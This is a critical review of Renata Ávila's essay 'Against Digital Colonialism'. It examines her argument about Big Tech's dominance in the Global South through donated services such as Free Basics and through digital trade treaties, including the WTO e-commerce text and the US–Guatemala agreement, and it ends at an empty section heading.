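# Renata Ávila's "Against Digital Colonialism": Its Argument, Evidence and Reception

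## The essay, its author and its argument

"Against Digital Colonialism" is an eleven-page essay by the Guatemalan human-rights lawyer Renata Ávila. The British think tank Autonomy published it on 22 September 2020 in *Platforming Equality*, a collection on the digital economy by Ávila, Nick Srnicek and colleagues. Ávila uses "digital colonialism" to mean dominance over other countries through control of digital infrastructure, data and computing power. She argues that Big Tech (the largest technology companies, chiefly Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft) is gaining this dominance over the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and that Chinese companies are joining in. In her account, the companies give away internet access and software that people and governments come to rely on, and international trade rules then keep those governments from changing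 course.

James Muldoon and Will Stronge edited the collection. Each contributor took one problem, reviewed the research on it and recommended policies to activists, city authorities and governments. Ávila's essay is structured like a policy brief, with a diagnosis, two cases (donated technology and global trade rules) and a remedy for each.

### From human-rights law to technology

Ávila's first case with international impact arose from the Guatemalan genocide, according to *Renata Ávila*, a biography from the Barcelona cultural centre CCCB. She represented Rigoberta Menchú Tum, the indigenous leader and Nobel Peace laureate. She later defended Julian Assange and WikiLeaks on a team led by the Spanish jurist Baltasar Garzón.

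Ávila returns to her WikiLeaks work in her writing on technology. In 2010 Visa, MasterCard, PayPal and others blocked payments to the organisation. In *Digital Sovereignty or Digital Colonialism?*, Ávila Pinto (2018), who publishes under one surname or both, treats the episode as proof that companies give way to political pressure. She reasons that sanctions could disrupt a government's daily business in the same way.

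From 2013 she also worked with the World Wide Web Foundation, which the web's inventor, Tim Berners-Lee, set up, on a campaign for human rights online that reached more than seventy-five countries. By 2017 she was that foundation's senior digital rights adviser. In 2018 she took over the Smart Citizenship Foundation (Ciudadanía Inteligente) in Santiago, Chile, which tries to strengthen Latin American democracies. Its annual report lists her as chief executive for that year. She no longer held the post when the essay came out, as the foundation had announced her successor six months earlier in *We have a new Executive Director!* (2020).

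By then she had a non-resident fellowship at Stanford and, according to Stanford PACS's *Renata Avila*, was writing a book on digital colonialism. TodaysArt's *Renata Avila*, a festival biography from her Web Foundation years, already mentions the book and lists its subjects as digital trade, technology sovereignty, digital inequality and artificial intelligence.

### How the idea grew

Ávila has written about digital colonialism since 2013, according to a conference biography at re:publica, but she did not coin the term. On his blog TechnoLlama, the legal scholar Andres Guadamuz traces it mostly to NetMundial, a series of meetings on digital inequality organised by the Brazilian government. Guadamuz joined Ávila on 28 October 2017 for a session at the Mozilla Festival in London, a yearly gathering of open-internet campaigners. Web Foundation's *Join us at Mozfest in London* (2017) gives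 the session's title as "Decentralization and Dignity against Digital Colonialism".

Participants in the session disagreed over who should act. Some wanted governments in developing countries to back local alternatives to Silicon Valley. Many others distrusted governments and preferred small, decentralised projects that communities would run themselves. Guadamuz thought both camps overlooked that a new app cannot beat such well-funded companies, and that these companies dominate partly because people like what they offer.

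Others at the festival were working on the same idea. Zamurd-Butt (2017), in *Henna Zamurd-Butt speaks to the women who are working*, interviewed activists from India, Kenya, Mexico and Pakistan about it. One of them, the Pakistani digital-rights activist Nighat Dad, described how a politician tried to discredit her as an agent of the social media companies when she campaigned against a law that curbed Pakistanis' rights online. Her account points to a danger in Ávila's argument, because a government that wants to control its own citizens can easily borrow the language of resistance to foreign technology.

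By 2018 Ávila had partly moved away from the decentralisers. In an interview that year for Mozilla's Internet Health Report, she said that grassroots movements could not do the job alone, and called on governments, municipalities, regions and cooperatives to help. She wanted reform in the spirit of antitrust law, a commons of knowledge and data, and publicly funded AI.

Her article in the human-rights journal *Sur*, also from 2018, goes further into law. Most of it concerns surveillance and technological dependence, but Ávila Pinto also treats trade as part of the explanation. She warns that some provisions of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, its transatlantic counterpart and the Trade in Services Agreement treat strict privacy law as a barrier to trade. She makes a related complaint that government purchasing rules favour the lowest price and that a government risks penalties if it prefers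 a national supplier.

Those three treaties were a weak basis for an argument at the time, because the United States had left the first in January 2017 and talks on the other two had stalled. In the 2020 essay, Ávila expanded her earlier concern with trade into one of her two main cases. She focused instead on the e-commerce negotiations at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a group of members was working on common rules for digital trade.

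In *Sur*, Ávila had called user data the raw material for machine learning and artificial intelligence. In the body of the 2020 essay, she discusses algorithms and computing power but does not mention AI by name, which is a little surprising since she had been asking for public AI two years earlier.

### The definition

Ávila gave her fullest definition of digital colonialism in the 2018 interview with the Internet Health Report. She described it as a "quasi-imperial power" that one dominant party holds over very many people without their explicit consent, and said it appears in "rules, designs, languages, cultures and belief systems". She compared technology empires' control of data and computing power to past empires' control of trade routes, railways and precious metals. The 2020 definition adds digital infrastructure to what technology empires control.

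Ávila uses "quasi-imperial" to describe people in one country making decisions, without military force, for people in another who have no say in them. Her example is an experiment in late 2017, when Facebook changed its news feed in Sri Lanka, Bolivia, Slovakia, Serbia, Guatemala and Cambodia, and visits to the pages of publications and organisations there dropped at once. Her point about consent is that nobody had asked the users. The six countries are all small markets, but only some of them were ever European colonies, and Slovakia is a member of the European Union.

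The rules in the definition include a company's terms of use as well as treaty clauses. Ávila uses "designs" to mean choices such as those behind the connection programmes she criticises in *Sur*, which put poor people online through a mobile phone and a fixed set of websites, so that they can consume but hardly create. Languages, cultures and belief systems are the least precise part of the definition, but a remark by Nanjira Sambuli, Ávila's colleague at the Web Foundation, helps illustrate them. Sambuli told Zamurd-Butt that Kenyan developers had absorbed the Silicon Valley model so thoroughly that they would set out to build something for farmers without thinking to talk to any.

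Data and computing power are each worth much less without the other. A country may produce plenty of data, but without large data centres it must rent processing from a company that has them, and that company may keep what it learns.

The interviewer raised the obvious objection that people use these services gladly. Ávila answered that freedom and democracy are at stake once a few central companies can monitor and mediate everyone's communications. This is a reason to fear the companies, but it does not yet explain why their dominance should be called colonialism rather than monopoly, since the same companies dominate in Germany and Canada.

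Her better answer is in the *Sur* article, which lists what the leading countries have and most others lack. They own the cables, servers and data and employ the specialists. Trade and patent law benefits them because it stops smaller countries from favouring their own producers. They also have capital to spend on experiments that may fail. On this account, a rich country could end its dependence on Google at great expense, but a poor one may be unable to. Readers can check this claim country by country, and the argument is stronger here than where it concerns cultures and belief systems.

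### What she takes from Michael Kwet, and what she adds

Ávila's account of how this power is structured draws on Michael Kwet, who published an article on the subject in *Race & Class* in 2019. In the abstract, reproduced in Statewatch's *The new issue of Race and Class*, Kwet argues that US multinationals exercise control through the system's architecture, which consists of software, hardware and network connectivity. Owners of these three layers can collect rent from all their users and watch what they do.

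The layers have to be considered together. Only its owner may inspect or change proprietary software, whereas anyone may use, study, change and share free software. A government that moves its offices to free software therefore gains some control, but Kwet points out in a later essay, *Digital colonialism*, that cloud services undo much of this gain, because the program runs on the company's computers, where the user cannot alter it. The country still depends on somebody else's hardware, which it reaches through cables that Google or Facebook may partly own. In *Sur*, Ávila had already reviewed the free-software laws of Brazil, Venezuela, Ecuador, Uruguay and Bolivia and concluded that adopting free software is not enough.

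Kwet describes an American empire, and Ávila adds China. She had described a race between the two powers in 2018, and in 2020 she treats Chinese companies as a growing part of the problem. Her main example is Jack Ma, then executive chairman of the online retailer Alibaba, who lobbied for e-commerce rules at the WTO's 2017 conference. The Press Trust of India, in *Jack Ma pitches for easier e-commerce rules* (2017), described these as easier and more transparent rules to help small businesses. The example is thin because an executive asking for favourable rules is evidence of ambition, but doesn't show that any country depends on Alibaba.

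Kwet rejects the view that the United States and China are equal contenders. He cites figures from the economist Sean Starrs, who ranked the world's largest listed companies by sector. American firms took 76 percent of profits in software and services, compared with 10 percent for Chinese firms. In technology hardware, the shares were 63 and 6 percent. Kwet adds that most of China's technology industry is dominant only inside China, with a few exceptions, including Huawei's 5G equipment, Hikvision and Dahua's surveillance cameras, and TikTok.

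Kwet has the stronger argument about the global balance around 2020, but world profit shares do not show how much a particular government depends on Chinese suppliers. If Huawei built a government's mobile network, that government depends on a Chinese supplier, however small China's share is elsewhere. Such cases would have supported Ávila's argument better than the example of Jack Ma does.

### The argument, step by step

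Ávila's argument can be set out in six steps. Her two cases bear on the second, third and sixth, so most of her evidence supports those steps. She largely asserts the other three.

1. The open internet becomes centralised. A network on which anyone could offer a service comes under the control of a few companies. Ávila treats this as common knowledge, and it is fair enough to do so. Guadamuz explains it by the American head start, the venture capital that followed, and the tendency of networks to reward whoever is already largest.

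2. The companies offer poor countries free services. Here she has evidence, since the programmes are public. The best known is Facebook's Free Basics, a case of zero-rating, which means letting people use chosen websites or apps without paying for mobile data. What remains open is the motive. In 2018 Ávila called such efforts "quasi-philanthropic" and said that they were mainly a way to collect data.

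3. Users, schools and governments come to depend on the services. Economists call the result lock-in: leaving a supplier costs so much that the user stays. For schools she can lean on Kwet, whose doctoral thesis, also called *Digital colonialism*, examines how technology multinationals supplied both products and teaching models to South African education. This is proper research, but on one country.

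4. Data and money flow out. Ávila asserts this more than she shows it. The mechanism is plausible, with advertising income and licence fees going to the company's home country and the data going to its servers. How much leaves, and how much a country gains in return from cheap and reliable services, are questions that need figures.

5. Local firms cannot compete. This too is largely assertion, and "cannot" is too strong. The Mexican lawyer Gisela Perez de Acha gave Zamurd-Butt a good account of how it might happen: a new chat program has no chance against WhatsApp if using WhatsApp costs no data and using the newcomer does. Yet TechnoLlama names Flipkart in India and B2W in Latin America as successful companies in their own regions. Online shops seem to survive where messaging apps do not, perhaps because a shop needs local warehouses and a messaging app mostly needs everyone's friends to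 be on it.

6. Trade treaties make the arrangement permanent. The negotiations were real, and so was the corporate lobbying around them. The permanence was a forecast, because in September 2020 the WTO group had not agreed on a text.

Ávila's argument relies more on the claim that countries become dependent on their suppliers than on the claim that local firms cannot compete. If local firms competed fairly well, she could still object that schools and ministries had no way to leave their suppliers. But if a country could drop a free service the next year, little of her objection would remain, and a treaty protecting that service would do only modest harm.

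### The quality of the sources

Ávila relies largely on news reports. These can establish that Facebook launched a programme in a given country or that an executive made a speech, but they are poor evidence for claims about cause and effect. Ávila makes several such claims, for instance that free services create lasting dependence or keep local competitors from growing.

Ávila twice cites a UN News (2018) story, once for a claim about the pandemic. The story cannot support that claim, because it dates from September 2018, more than a year before Covid-19 was identified. It summarises a poverty index for 104 mainly low- and middle-income countries, which counted 1.3 billion poor people, half of them under 18. It also contains nothing about technology or datasets. The footnote may simply be misplaced.

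The *Sur* article has similar weaknesses. Its notes rely heavily on press reports, and Ávila Pinto writes that Microsoft announced in April 2008 that it would stop security updates for Windows XP, which left a Latin American country's border-entry system exposed. Microsoft ended those updates in April 2014. The example still holds, because the border system did run on software that only a foreign company could repair, but readers should check her cases before using them.

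## Free internet access and donated software: the dependency and her remedy

Ávila traces the path from gift to lock-in for internet access, schools and governments.

### How zero-rating works

Most people in poor countries go online by phone and pay for data as they use it. In *The visual features of Facebook’s “free” access*, the communication scholar Toussaint Nothias (2022) puts the price of a gigabyte at 5.8 percent of an average monthly income in Africa, compared with 0.7 percent in the United States. Phone users can still open a zero-rated site when they have no credit left.

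Facebook first offered free access in 2010 with Facebook Zero, a text-only version of its site that it presented as a business venture. It adopted philanthropic language in 2013 with a partnership called Internet.org. The partnership's app launched in Zambia in July 2014 with 13 free services, including Facebook, Wikipedia, a maternal health site and a job portal. Facebook renamed the app Free Basics in 2015.

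The operators carried this traffic free of charge because Mark Zuckerberg had promised them paying customers. *Access granted* (Nothias, 2020) describes how he told an industry congress in 2014 that people who got a taste of the internet would soon want to buy the rest. The interviewer on stage called the service a "gateway drug". The pitch suggests a commercial motive, though Facebook may well have wanted to help too.

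Free Basics also lets Facebook (now Meta) see what people do on other companies' sites. According to the Human Rights Research Center's *The Cost of Meta's Free Basics* (2026), each request passes through Meta's servers, which also store the cookies that a browser would normally keep on the phone. Meta can therefore collect data on people who have never opened a Facebook account.

The best evidence of dependence concerns publishers. In Zambia, online news sites began posting whole articles on Facebook because readers who followed a link to the newspaper's own site would have had to pay for the data. In 2020 Facebook launched Discover, which opens any website for free but strips out the images. Researchers who tested it in the Philippines found most sites full of grey boxes, while Facebook's own site kept its features. Nothias reports both cases. They fit Ávila's argument well because a newspaper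 that has moved its readers to Facebook cannot easily move them back.

### India's ban and the spread in Africa

In India, activists campaigning as Save the Internet argued that Facebook was breaking net neutrality, the principle that network operators should treat all traffic alike. Facebook responded with a huge advertising campaign and prompted its Indian users to send the regulator a pre-written email of support. Facebook lost in February 2016, when the regulator banned operators from charging different prices for different data services (Meyer, 2016, *Facebook’s Free Basics Service Just Became Illegal In India*).

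That September the Indian operator Jio entered the market with a better offer, months of free data for the whole internet, and prices collapsed. The ban did not keep Facebook out of the business of connecting Indians, since it bought almost a tenth of Jio's parent company, Jio Platforms, in 2020.

Many observers thought the ban meant the end of Free Basics, and Nothias set out to check. Internet.org's website listed 65 countries in July 2019, 30 of them in Africa, but the site had been dormant for years. So Nothias used a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be in another country, to open the Free Basics address as if from nearly every country in Africa. The landing page showed whether the service was available and through which operator.

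The service was live in 28 African countries, including Botswana, which was missing from the official list. Congo, Morocco and Chad were on the list but no longer had it. Counting those three and Egypt, which had banned it, 32 African countries had the service at some point. The method shows only where the service was available, and Facebook would not say how many people used it.

Facebook met little resistance partly because it changed its methods. It gave up the big publicity campaigns and worked with civil society instead, starting with a scheme that helped 100 organisations adapt their websites for Free Basics. By early 2019 it had partnered with more than 20 groups in 15 African countries for a single online-safety event.

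Digital-rights groups also had more urgent problems. Between 2014 and 2016, governments restricted internet access during about a third of elections in sub-Saharan Africa. The Ugandan social entrepreneur Sherifah Tumusiime had planned to write a post against Free Basics in 2016, but on election day the government blocked social media and mobile money, so Tumusiime wrote about that instead.

Ávila says in a footnote that African digital-rights groups were "easily neutralised". Nothias's study gives this only limited support. It shows that Facebook built ties with organisations that might otherwise have criticised it. But groups from Uganda, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria signed an open letter against Internet.org in 2015, and Facebook met some of their demands by changing the name and allowing secure connections. Nothias doesn't show that any group dropped its objections because of Facebook's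 money, and Ávila's phrase wrongly suggests that groups gave in when they were choosing their priorities.

Some African experts also saw value in zero-rating. Research ICT Africa, a think tank, argued in 2016 that it helped first-time users and could increase competition when a smaller operator offered it. Facebook's main partner, Airtel, was usually not the market leader. Hoskins (2019), in *Beyond ‘zero sum’*, likewise wanted regulators to judge such offers by local conditions, which seems more sensible than banning or welcoming them all.

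### What became of Free Basics and Loon

Operators charged some users of Facebook's free services, according to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal obtained and the Benton Institute's *Facebook Promised Poor Countries Free Internet. People Got Charged Anyway* summarises. These charges rose from about $1.3 million to $7.8 million a month in the year to July 2021, adjusted for purchasing power. The Record puts the number of users at about 300 million, so the average was under three cents per user a month. Users who were charged often found out only when their prepaid balance had run out.

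Meta has since left much of the connectivity business. In 2022 it ended Express Wi-Fi, which was selling cheap internet access through local shopkeepers in over 30 countries, according to TechCabal's *Meta quietly shuts down its low-cost internet program across Africa* (2022). Techdirt's *Facebook Backs Away From Broadband After Years Of Clumsy Global Controversy* reports that Meta also closed the division that had worked on drones and cables.

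Free Basics seems to have survived. The Human Rights Research Center says it still runs in more than 55 countries, though the Center is not a very careful source. It lists Bolivia and Papua New Guinea among countries that banned the service, but the article it cites has a headline about Facebook quietly pulling out.

Zero-rating is still in use. In December 2026 the South African operator Telkom began giving customers who run out of data 30 megabytes of Instagram a day. They can browse and send messages but must pay to post, and a banner offers them a data bundle (Mogotlane, 2026, *Instagram joins SA's zero-rated revolution*). This closely resembles Ávila's earlier complaint that such schemes let poor people consume but hardly create. But Mogotlane also cites 2018 research that found poorer South Africans as likely to use Facebook as richer ones, and attributed this to zero-rating and a low-data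 version of the app.

Google's Project Loon used balloons in the stratosphere to carry mobile signals to remote areas. Telkom Kenya began selling the service in July 2020, two months before Ávila's essay came out. Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced the end of Loon the following January. Capacity Media's *Pop goes Telkom Kenya’s rural coverage as Loon sinks its balloons* quotes Loon's chief executive as saying the company could not get costs low enough. Service in Kenya was due to stop on 1 March 2021, according to ITWeb Africa's *Alphabet’s Loon deflates*. Eight months is too short for much lock-in, so Loon is better evidence that a country that relies on a foreign company's experiment for rural coverage may lose that coverage when the experiment fails.

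### The gains from connection, and who controls it

The strongest evidence against Ávila's pessimism comes from the economists Jonas Hjort and Jonas Poulsen, in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2019). Undersea cables reached different African coasts at different times around 2010, and fast internet then spread along existing land cables. Hjort and Poulsen compared people living within about 500 metres of a land cable with those living further away, before and after the undersea cable arrived.

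They used three sets of surveys covering 12 countries. Employment rose by 3.1 percent in South Africa and by 6.9 and 13.2 percent in the other two groups of countries, relative to places off the network. Less educated workers gained too, and other areas did not seem to lose jobs as a result.

David Roodman reanalysed the study in 2024 and attributed its results largely to mapping errors and to the use of a 500-metre zone, when almost all the location data was less precise than that. The benefit may be real, but its size is now very uncertain.

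Even if the original figures are right, they concern fast access to the whole internet, whereas Free Basics offers slow access to a small part of it. The figures also do not settle who should own the connection. A country can gain jobs from a cable and still be in a weak position if one foreign company can raise the price or switch it off. The gain creates this weakness, because the country would be harmed by losing the service.

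Several African governments now treat ownership as a separate question. Starlink, the American satellite internet service, had launched in eight African countries by the end of 2023, doubled that in 2024 and added seven more by July 2025, according to TeleGeography's *Starlink Expanding in Africa*. Namibia turned it down over local-ownership rules, and similar rules in South Africa have delayed its entry indefinitely. Kenya reportedly gave it a waiver. African Business' *The long read* (2026) reports that Amazon's rival service, if Kenya licenses it, will need 30 percent Kenyan ownership within three years. These rules keep rural people without any connection waiting while negotiations continue.

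### Schools

Ávila argues that when a company donates software to a school, children and teachers learn to work with that product, the school then finds it too costly to switch, and the data that pupils produce goes to the company.

Ávila relies mainly on Kwet's research on Operation Phakisa Education, a programme the South African government launched in 2015 to bring computers and digital lessons to public schools faster. Kwet reports that officials and industry worked out the plan in private and disregarded a 2007 government policy of preferring free software. Kwet also warns that centrally managed devices would make it easy to monitor pupils.

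This is good evidence of how suppliers get into education policy but weak evidence of lock-in, since Kwet was writing about a plan in its early years. South Africa has also been slow to deliver the machines. In 2019 President Cyril Ramaphosa promised every pupil a tablet within six years, but the government missed that deadline.

Better evidence of lock-in comes from Denmark. In July 2022 the Danish data-protection agency banned schools in Helsingør from using Google's laptops and classroom software, because the municipality had not properly assessed the risks to pupils' data. In September the agency suspended the ban to give the municipality time to comply. Lessons depended on Google so heavily that even a determined regulator in a rich country could not simply remove it.

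In October 2025 the Austrian data-protection authority found that Microsoft's education software had tracked a pupil unlawfully. Products built by governments have also raised privacy concerns. Human Rights Watch examined online learning products that governments recommended during the pandemic, and reported in 2022 that 39 of the 42 governments that had built their own products put children's privacy at risk or infringed it. So a ministry that replaces Google with a local system could easily end up with one that is just as intrusive.

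The claim about habits is the least certain. Children who learn on one company's software probably find it easier to keep using it, but adults change programs fairly often. Neither Kwet's research nor the European cases cover pupils' working lives.

### Governments and the supplier who leaves

Ávila worries that governments could lose access to the technology they depend on, as well as being locked into it. Her examples are Russia and Iran, both under American sanctions, and the code-sharing site GitHub. In July 2019 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, restricted the accounts of developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with American sanctions. Iranian developers, who had no say in either decision, got full service back in January 2021, after GitHub obtained a licence from the US government.

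A case from India in 2025 supports Ávila's point better, because India was not under sanctions. In July the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refining company in which Russia's Rosneft owns about 49 percent. Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services within days, although India had not joined the sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them. According to press reports, Nayara had by then moved its email to an Indian provider. The risk is therefore real. Nayara could replace its email fairly quickly, but a tax office could not move twenty years of records out of one supplier's format as fast.

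Commercial withdrawals tend to be gentler. When Meta closed Workplace, its communication tool for employers, it kept the price unchanged until August 2024, halved it for a year and then made access free. Customers could export their data. Meta's only preferred replacement was a Zoom product, so customers who followed its advice moved from one American supplier to another. Ávila had mentioned Workplace under its earlier name, Facebook at Work, in a footnote on Argentina.

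An organization can own powerful computers and still depend on foreign servers. Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, runs some of the largest supercomputers in the Global South but keeps strategic oil data on North American servers, according to an interview in the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 7* (2026).

Ávila's examples on policing and deportation come from inside the United States. The data-analysis company Palantir gave New Orleans its software from 2012, and the police used it to identify people likely to be involved in violence. Because the software was a gift, it avoided the usual purchasing process, and members of the city council learned of the donation only when journalists reported it in 2018. Amazon has supplied cloud computing to the US immigration authorities.

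Neither case can show that one country dominates another. The New Orleans case shows how a donation can escape scrutiny even in a city with an elected council and a free press, and it is reasonable to expect the same where oversight is weaker. The Amazon example is less useful because it shows a company serving its own government. That might worry a foreign ministry that stores its files with Amazon, but Ávila would need a case in which such files were misused.

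### Her remedies

Ávila proposes that schools teach children how technology is made and that governments favour local and open systems in their purchasing. She also wants governments to regulate donations, keep a public registry of projects that companies describe as for the "public good", and assess how a system would affect people's rights before accepting it.

The Indian state of Kerala has tried something close to the first two. Its public schools moved to free software in the 2000s, and the state agency in charge, now called KITE, maintains its own version of the Linux operating system and trains teachers to use it. In 2019 KITE estimated that this had saved 30 billion rupees, roughly $430 million, on 200,000 computers.

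That figure is generous because it assumes the state would otherwise have paid about 150,000 rupees per machine for licences, when such a large customer could surely have bargained for much less. It also leaves out the cost of the agency's own engineers and trainers. Still, the policy has outlasted changes of government, and the engineers and trainers are also a benefit, because the state now employs people who can repair and adapt what its schools use.

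Kerala also shows the limit of the remedy. When the pandemic closed schools, the same agency adopted Google's free classroom platform for live lessons, and the free software on the schools' own computers was little help once teaching moved to Google's servers.

South Africa also had a written preference for free software, but according to Kwet, officials ignored it when they planned Operation Phakisa. The difference between Kerala and South Africa seems to lie more in staff than in law, since Kerala paid an agency to carry out its policy. A poor country that copies only the written preference should expect South Africa's result. Trade treaties may also restrict its freedom to prefer local suppliers.

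Governments can sometimes do better by building a shared service themselves. Brazil's central bank, for example, runs Pix, an instant-payment system that the Institute of Network Cultures interview describes as necessary for bringing poor people into the banking system. But few central banks have Brazil's money and engineers.

The rules on donations would be much cheaper, and they are the most convincing part of Ávila's programme. If New Orleans had treated donated software like a purchase, the council would have known about Palantir in 2012. With a public registry, Nothias would not have had to connect to country after country to find out where Free Basics existed. The registry could list the partners, the data collected and the date the free period ends.

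Rights assessments are harder to do well. Egypt reportedly banned Free Basics because Facebook refused to let the government spy on its users, and a government of that kind would write an assessment to suit itself. The assessor would have to be someone whom neither the ministry nor the donor could dismiss.

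## Digital trade rules: the treaty she feared and the cooperation she proposed

Ávila's domestic remedies only work if a government can change its own rules, and she thinks trade agreements take that freedom away. She calls these agreements the main vehicle of digital colonisation because they bind later governments, can take decades to change, are negotiated with little public scrutiny, and are expensive to break, since the other parties may retaliate with tariffs.

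### Companies in diplomacy

Ávila uses "polylateralism" to describe companies taking part in diplomacy alongside states. The scholar Geoffrey Wiseman had used the word in 1999 for states' official dealings with non-state bodies, but Ávila means it as a criticism. Her example is Jack Ma's appearance at the WTO's ministerial conference in Buenos Aires in December 2017. Ma launched an initiative there with the WTO and the World Economic Forum to promote online trade by small firms. Two days later, 71 WTO members announced that they would work towards negotiations on e-commerce.

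China was not one of the 71 and joined only in January 2019, so although Ma had access to the conference, he doesn't seem to have been speaking for his government or to have quickly persuaded it to join.

Technology companies probably have more influence in national capitals. The campaign group GRAIN estimates that they spent $170 million on lobbying in the European Union and $109 million in the United States in 2025. But they can lose even there, as they did in Washington in 2023.

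### What became of the global treaty

Ávila predicted that 2021 might end with a global treaty on data flows. By that December, negotiators had broadly agreed on only eight articles, on subjects such as spam and electronic signatures.

In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for proposals to guarantee free data flows, limit rules that keep data inside a country, and protect source code, the human-readable text of a program. The Biden administration wanted to stay free to regulate technology companies at home, which is close to Ávila's argument. The remaining negotiators finalised a text in July 2024, according to Digital Watch's *E-commerce agreement expected to move forward on an interim basis*, and left those guarantees out.

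Adding the text to the WTO's rules requires the consent of all members. The participants asked for it in February and December 2025 but did not get it either time, so 66 members agreed at the next ministerial conference, in Yaoundé in March 2026, to bring the treaty into force among themselves. The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) contains the full text and lists the participants, which include China but not the United States, India, Brazil or Guatemala. The American absence is odd because the first Trump administration pressed for the talks in 2017 (Kanth, *MC14*, 2026).

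The text has 38 articles, and most concern practical matters. Customs authorities must accept their forms electronically, and parties must have laws against online fraud and some legal protection for personal data. Under many other articles, a government need only "endeavour" to do something. No article protects source code or guarantees free data flows, and a privacy law may restrict data transfers abroad as long as it gives companies some general way to make them. The treaty does not cover government procurement, so it would not stop a ministry from preferring local or free software.

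The ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as a downloaded film, is much firmer. Governments may still charge internal taxes, and the parties must review the ban in its fifth year. India and South Africa have long argued that such bans cost poor countries revenue. WTO members had renewed a temporary ban covering all of them since 1998, but in Yaoundé they could not agree to extend it. It had lapsed by the time Law360 published *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. WTO members have therefore regained the right to charge these duties, but those that join the new treaty will give it up.

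The treaty's rules on withdrawal and amendment are also relevant to Ávila's four reasons. Any party may leave on 60 days' notice, so a later government would not be legally bound for decades. Changing the treaty is harder, because the parties must first agree on an amendment by consensus and two thirds must then accept it.

Her complaint about public scrutiny is stronger. During the talks, the public saw the draft mainly through leaks. Ziegler (2026), in *WTO*, reports that Switzerland is now holding a public consultation on the agreement until 28 January 2027. But a party needs the consent of all the others to opt out of individual articles, so in practice the Swiss can only accept or reject the whole text.

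The treaty is not yet in force. It needs 45 acceptances, of which the European Union's would count as 27, and participants aim to bring it into force by mid-2027, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. At a WTO meeting in July 2026, the United States and Brazil joined India and Pakistan in questioning its legal status. Pakistan said it had no problem with the substance but objected to the use of WTO staff and institutions without all members' consent (Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026)).

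Ávila was therefore wrong about the date and, more importantly, about the content.

### Could a parliament still audit an algorithm?

Ávila worries that source-code clauses would stop legislators from examining an algorithm that scores pupils. Under such a clause, a parliament might be unable to require companies selling this software to give their source code to the education ministry for an audit.

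The WTO text would allow this. If state schools buy the software, the procurement exclusion applies. If private schools or parents buy it, the treaty applies but has no source-code rule that the law would violate. The government would still have to publish the law promptly and respect its older WTO commitments, for instance by not singling out foreign companies where it has promised equal treatment.

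The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since July 2020, is much stricter. Article 19.16 forbids a government from demanding source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using another party's software. The imagined law would do what the article forbids, at least for software sold to private schools, since this agreement's digital chapter also excludes government procurement.

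Under an exception in the same article, a regulator or court may demand the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if it guards against disclosure. A parliament could therefore empower a regulator to inspect the software after complaints about unfair scores. The parliament would have more trouble requiring every supplier to hand over its code in advance, and it could not safely open the code to parents or independent researchers.

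An auditor can also learn a lot without seeing the code, for example by submitting invented pupil records that differ only in the child's neighbourhood and comparing the scores. The clause doesn't prevent this, though finding the cause of an unfair score may require the code. Ávila is right that such clauses restrict democratic oversight, but they restrict it less than she suggests.

### The same clauses in smaller agreements

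The strictest digital rules of recent years appear in agreements between a few countries. One is the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade that Guatemala, Ávila's country, signed with the United States on 30 January 2026. Its Article 3.4 bars Guatemala from making American companies hand over source code as a condition for doing business, with an exception for regulators and courts (Digital Policy Alert's *Guatemala and United States adopted Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*). The table compares it with the WTO text.

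| Subject | WTO text, March 2026 | US–Guatemala agreement, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | No rule | Guatemala may not demand it from American companies as a condition for doing business |
| Data transfers | No guarantee of free transfer; privacy law may restrict it | Guatemala must ensure free transfer across "trusted borders" and accept American data protection as adequate |
| Taxes on digital services | Allowed within existing WTO rules | Guatemala may not impose taxes that discriminate against American companies |
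| Customs duties on electronic transmissions | Banned between parties, with a review in the fifth year | Banned for Guatemala |

Digital Policy Alert also records Guatemala's commitment to accept American data protection as adequate. A country's privacy regulator would normally judge for itself whether another country protects data well enough, but Guatemala has settled that question by treaty.

The agreement also requires Guatemala to support a permanent worldwide ban on duties on electronic transmissions at the WTO, according to Digital Policy Alert. The two governments had agreed on the agreement's outline in November 2025, in the White House's *Joint Statement on Framework for United States-Guatemala Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025).

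By September 2026 Guatemala had completed 44 of the agreement's 145 required actions, spread over 18 state institutions (Canal Antigua's *Guatemala por completar 101 compromisos en acuerdo arancelario con EE. UU* (2026)). In October business leaders counted 20 laws that the country still had to reform (Prensa Libre's *Guatemala debe reformar 20 leyes para cumplir acuerdo comercial con EE. UU* (2026)). These figures cover the whole agreement, not just digital trade.

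Business leaders had also warned in August that the election campaign and the change of government in 2028 could threaten compliance, according to Prensa Libre. They wanted the next government to be bound, as Ávila would expect, but were not sure it would be.

Malaysia agreed to similar terms with the United States in 2025. The left-wing outlet Peoples Dispatch quotes clauses from the agreement on data transfers and on taxes that discriminate against American companies. Malaysia also takes part in the WTO treaty, but that treaty's looser terms do not release it from its promises to the United States.

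The danger Ávila described is therefore real, and it now lies mainly in these smaller agreements, some of which are older than her essay. After the United States left the Trans-Pacific Partnership, the other eleven countries kept most of it, including rules on data flows and source code. Their version took effect in December 2018 and now binds Mexico, Peru and Chile. Ávila had warned about the Trans-Pacific Partnership in her 2018 article for *Sur*, and would have done better to keep discussing it in 2020.

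Small countries are also weaker in these talks. At the WTO, a government that dislikes a clause can seek allies among dozens of others, but Guatemala negotiated alone with a far larger country, which offered a revised tariff on Guatemalan exports. LAPEG (2024), in a policy brief from Georgetown University's law school, observes that Latin American countries sign many digital trade treaties but have no model of their own and tend to copy existing ones. This supports Ávila's view that people elsewhere write the rules.

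### The case for common rules

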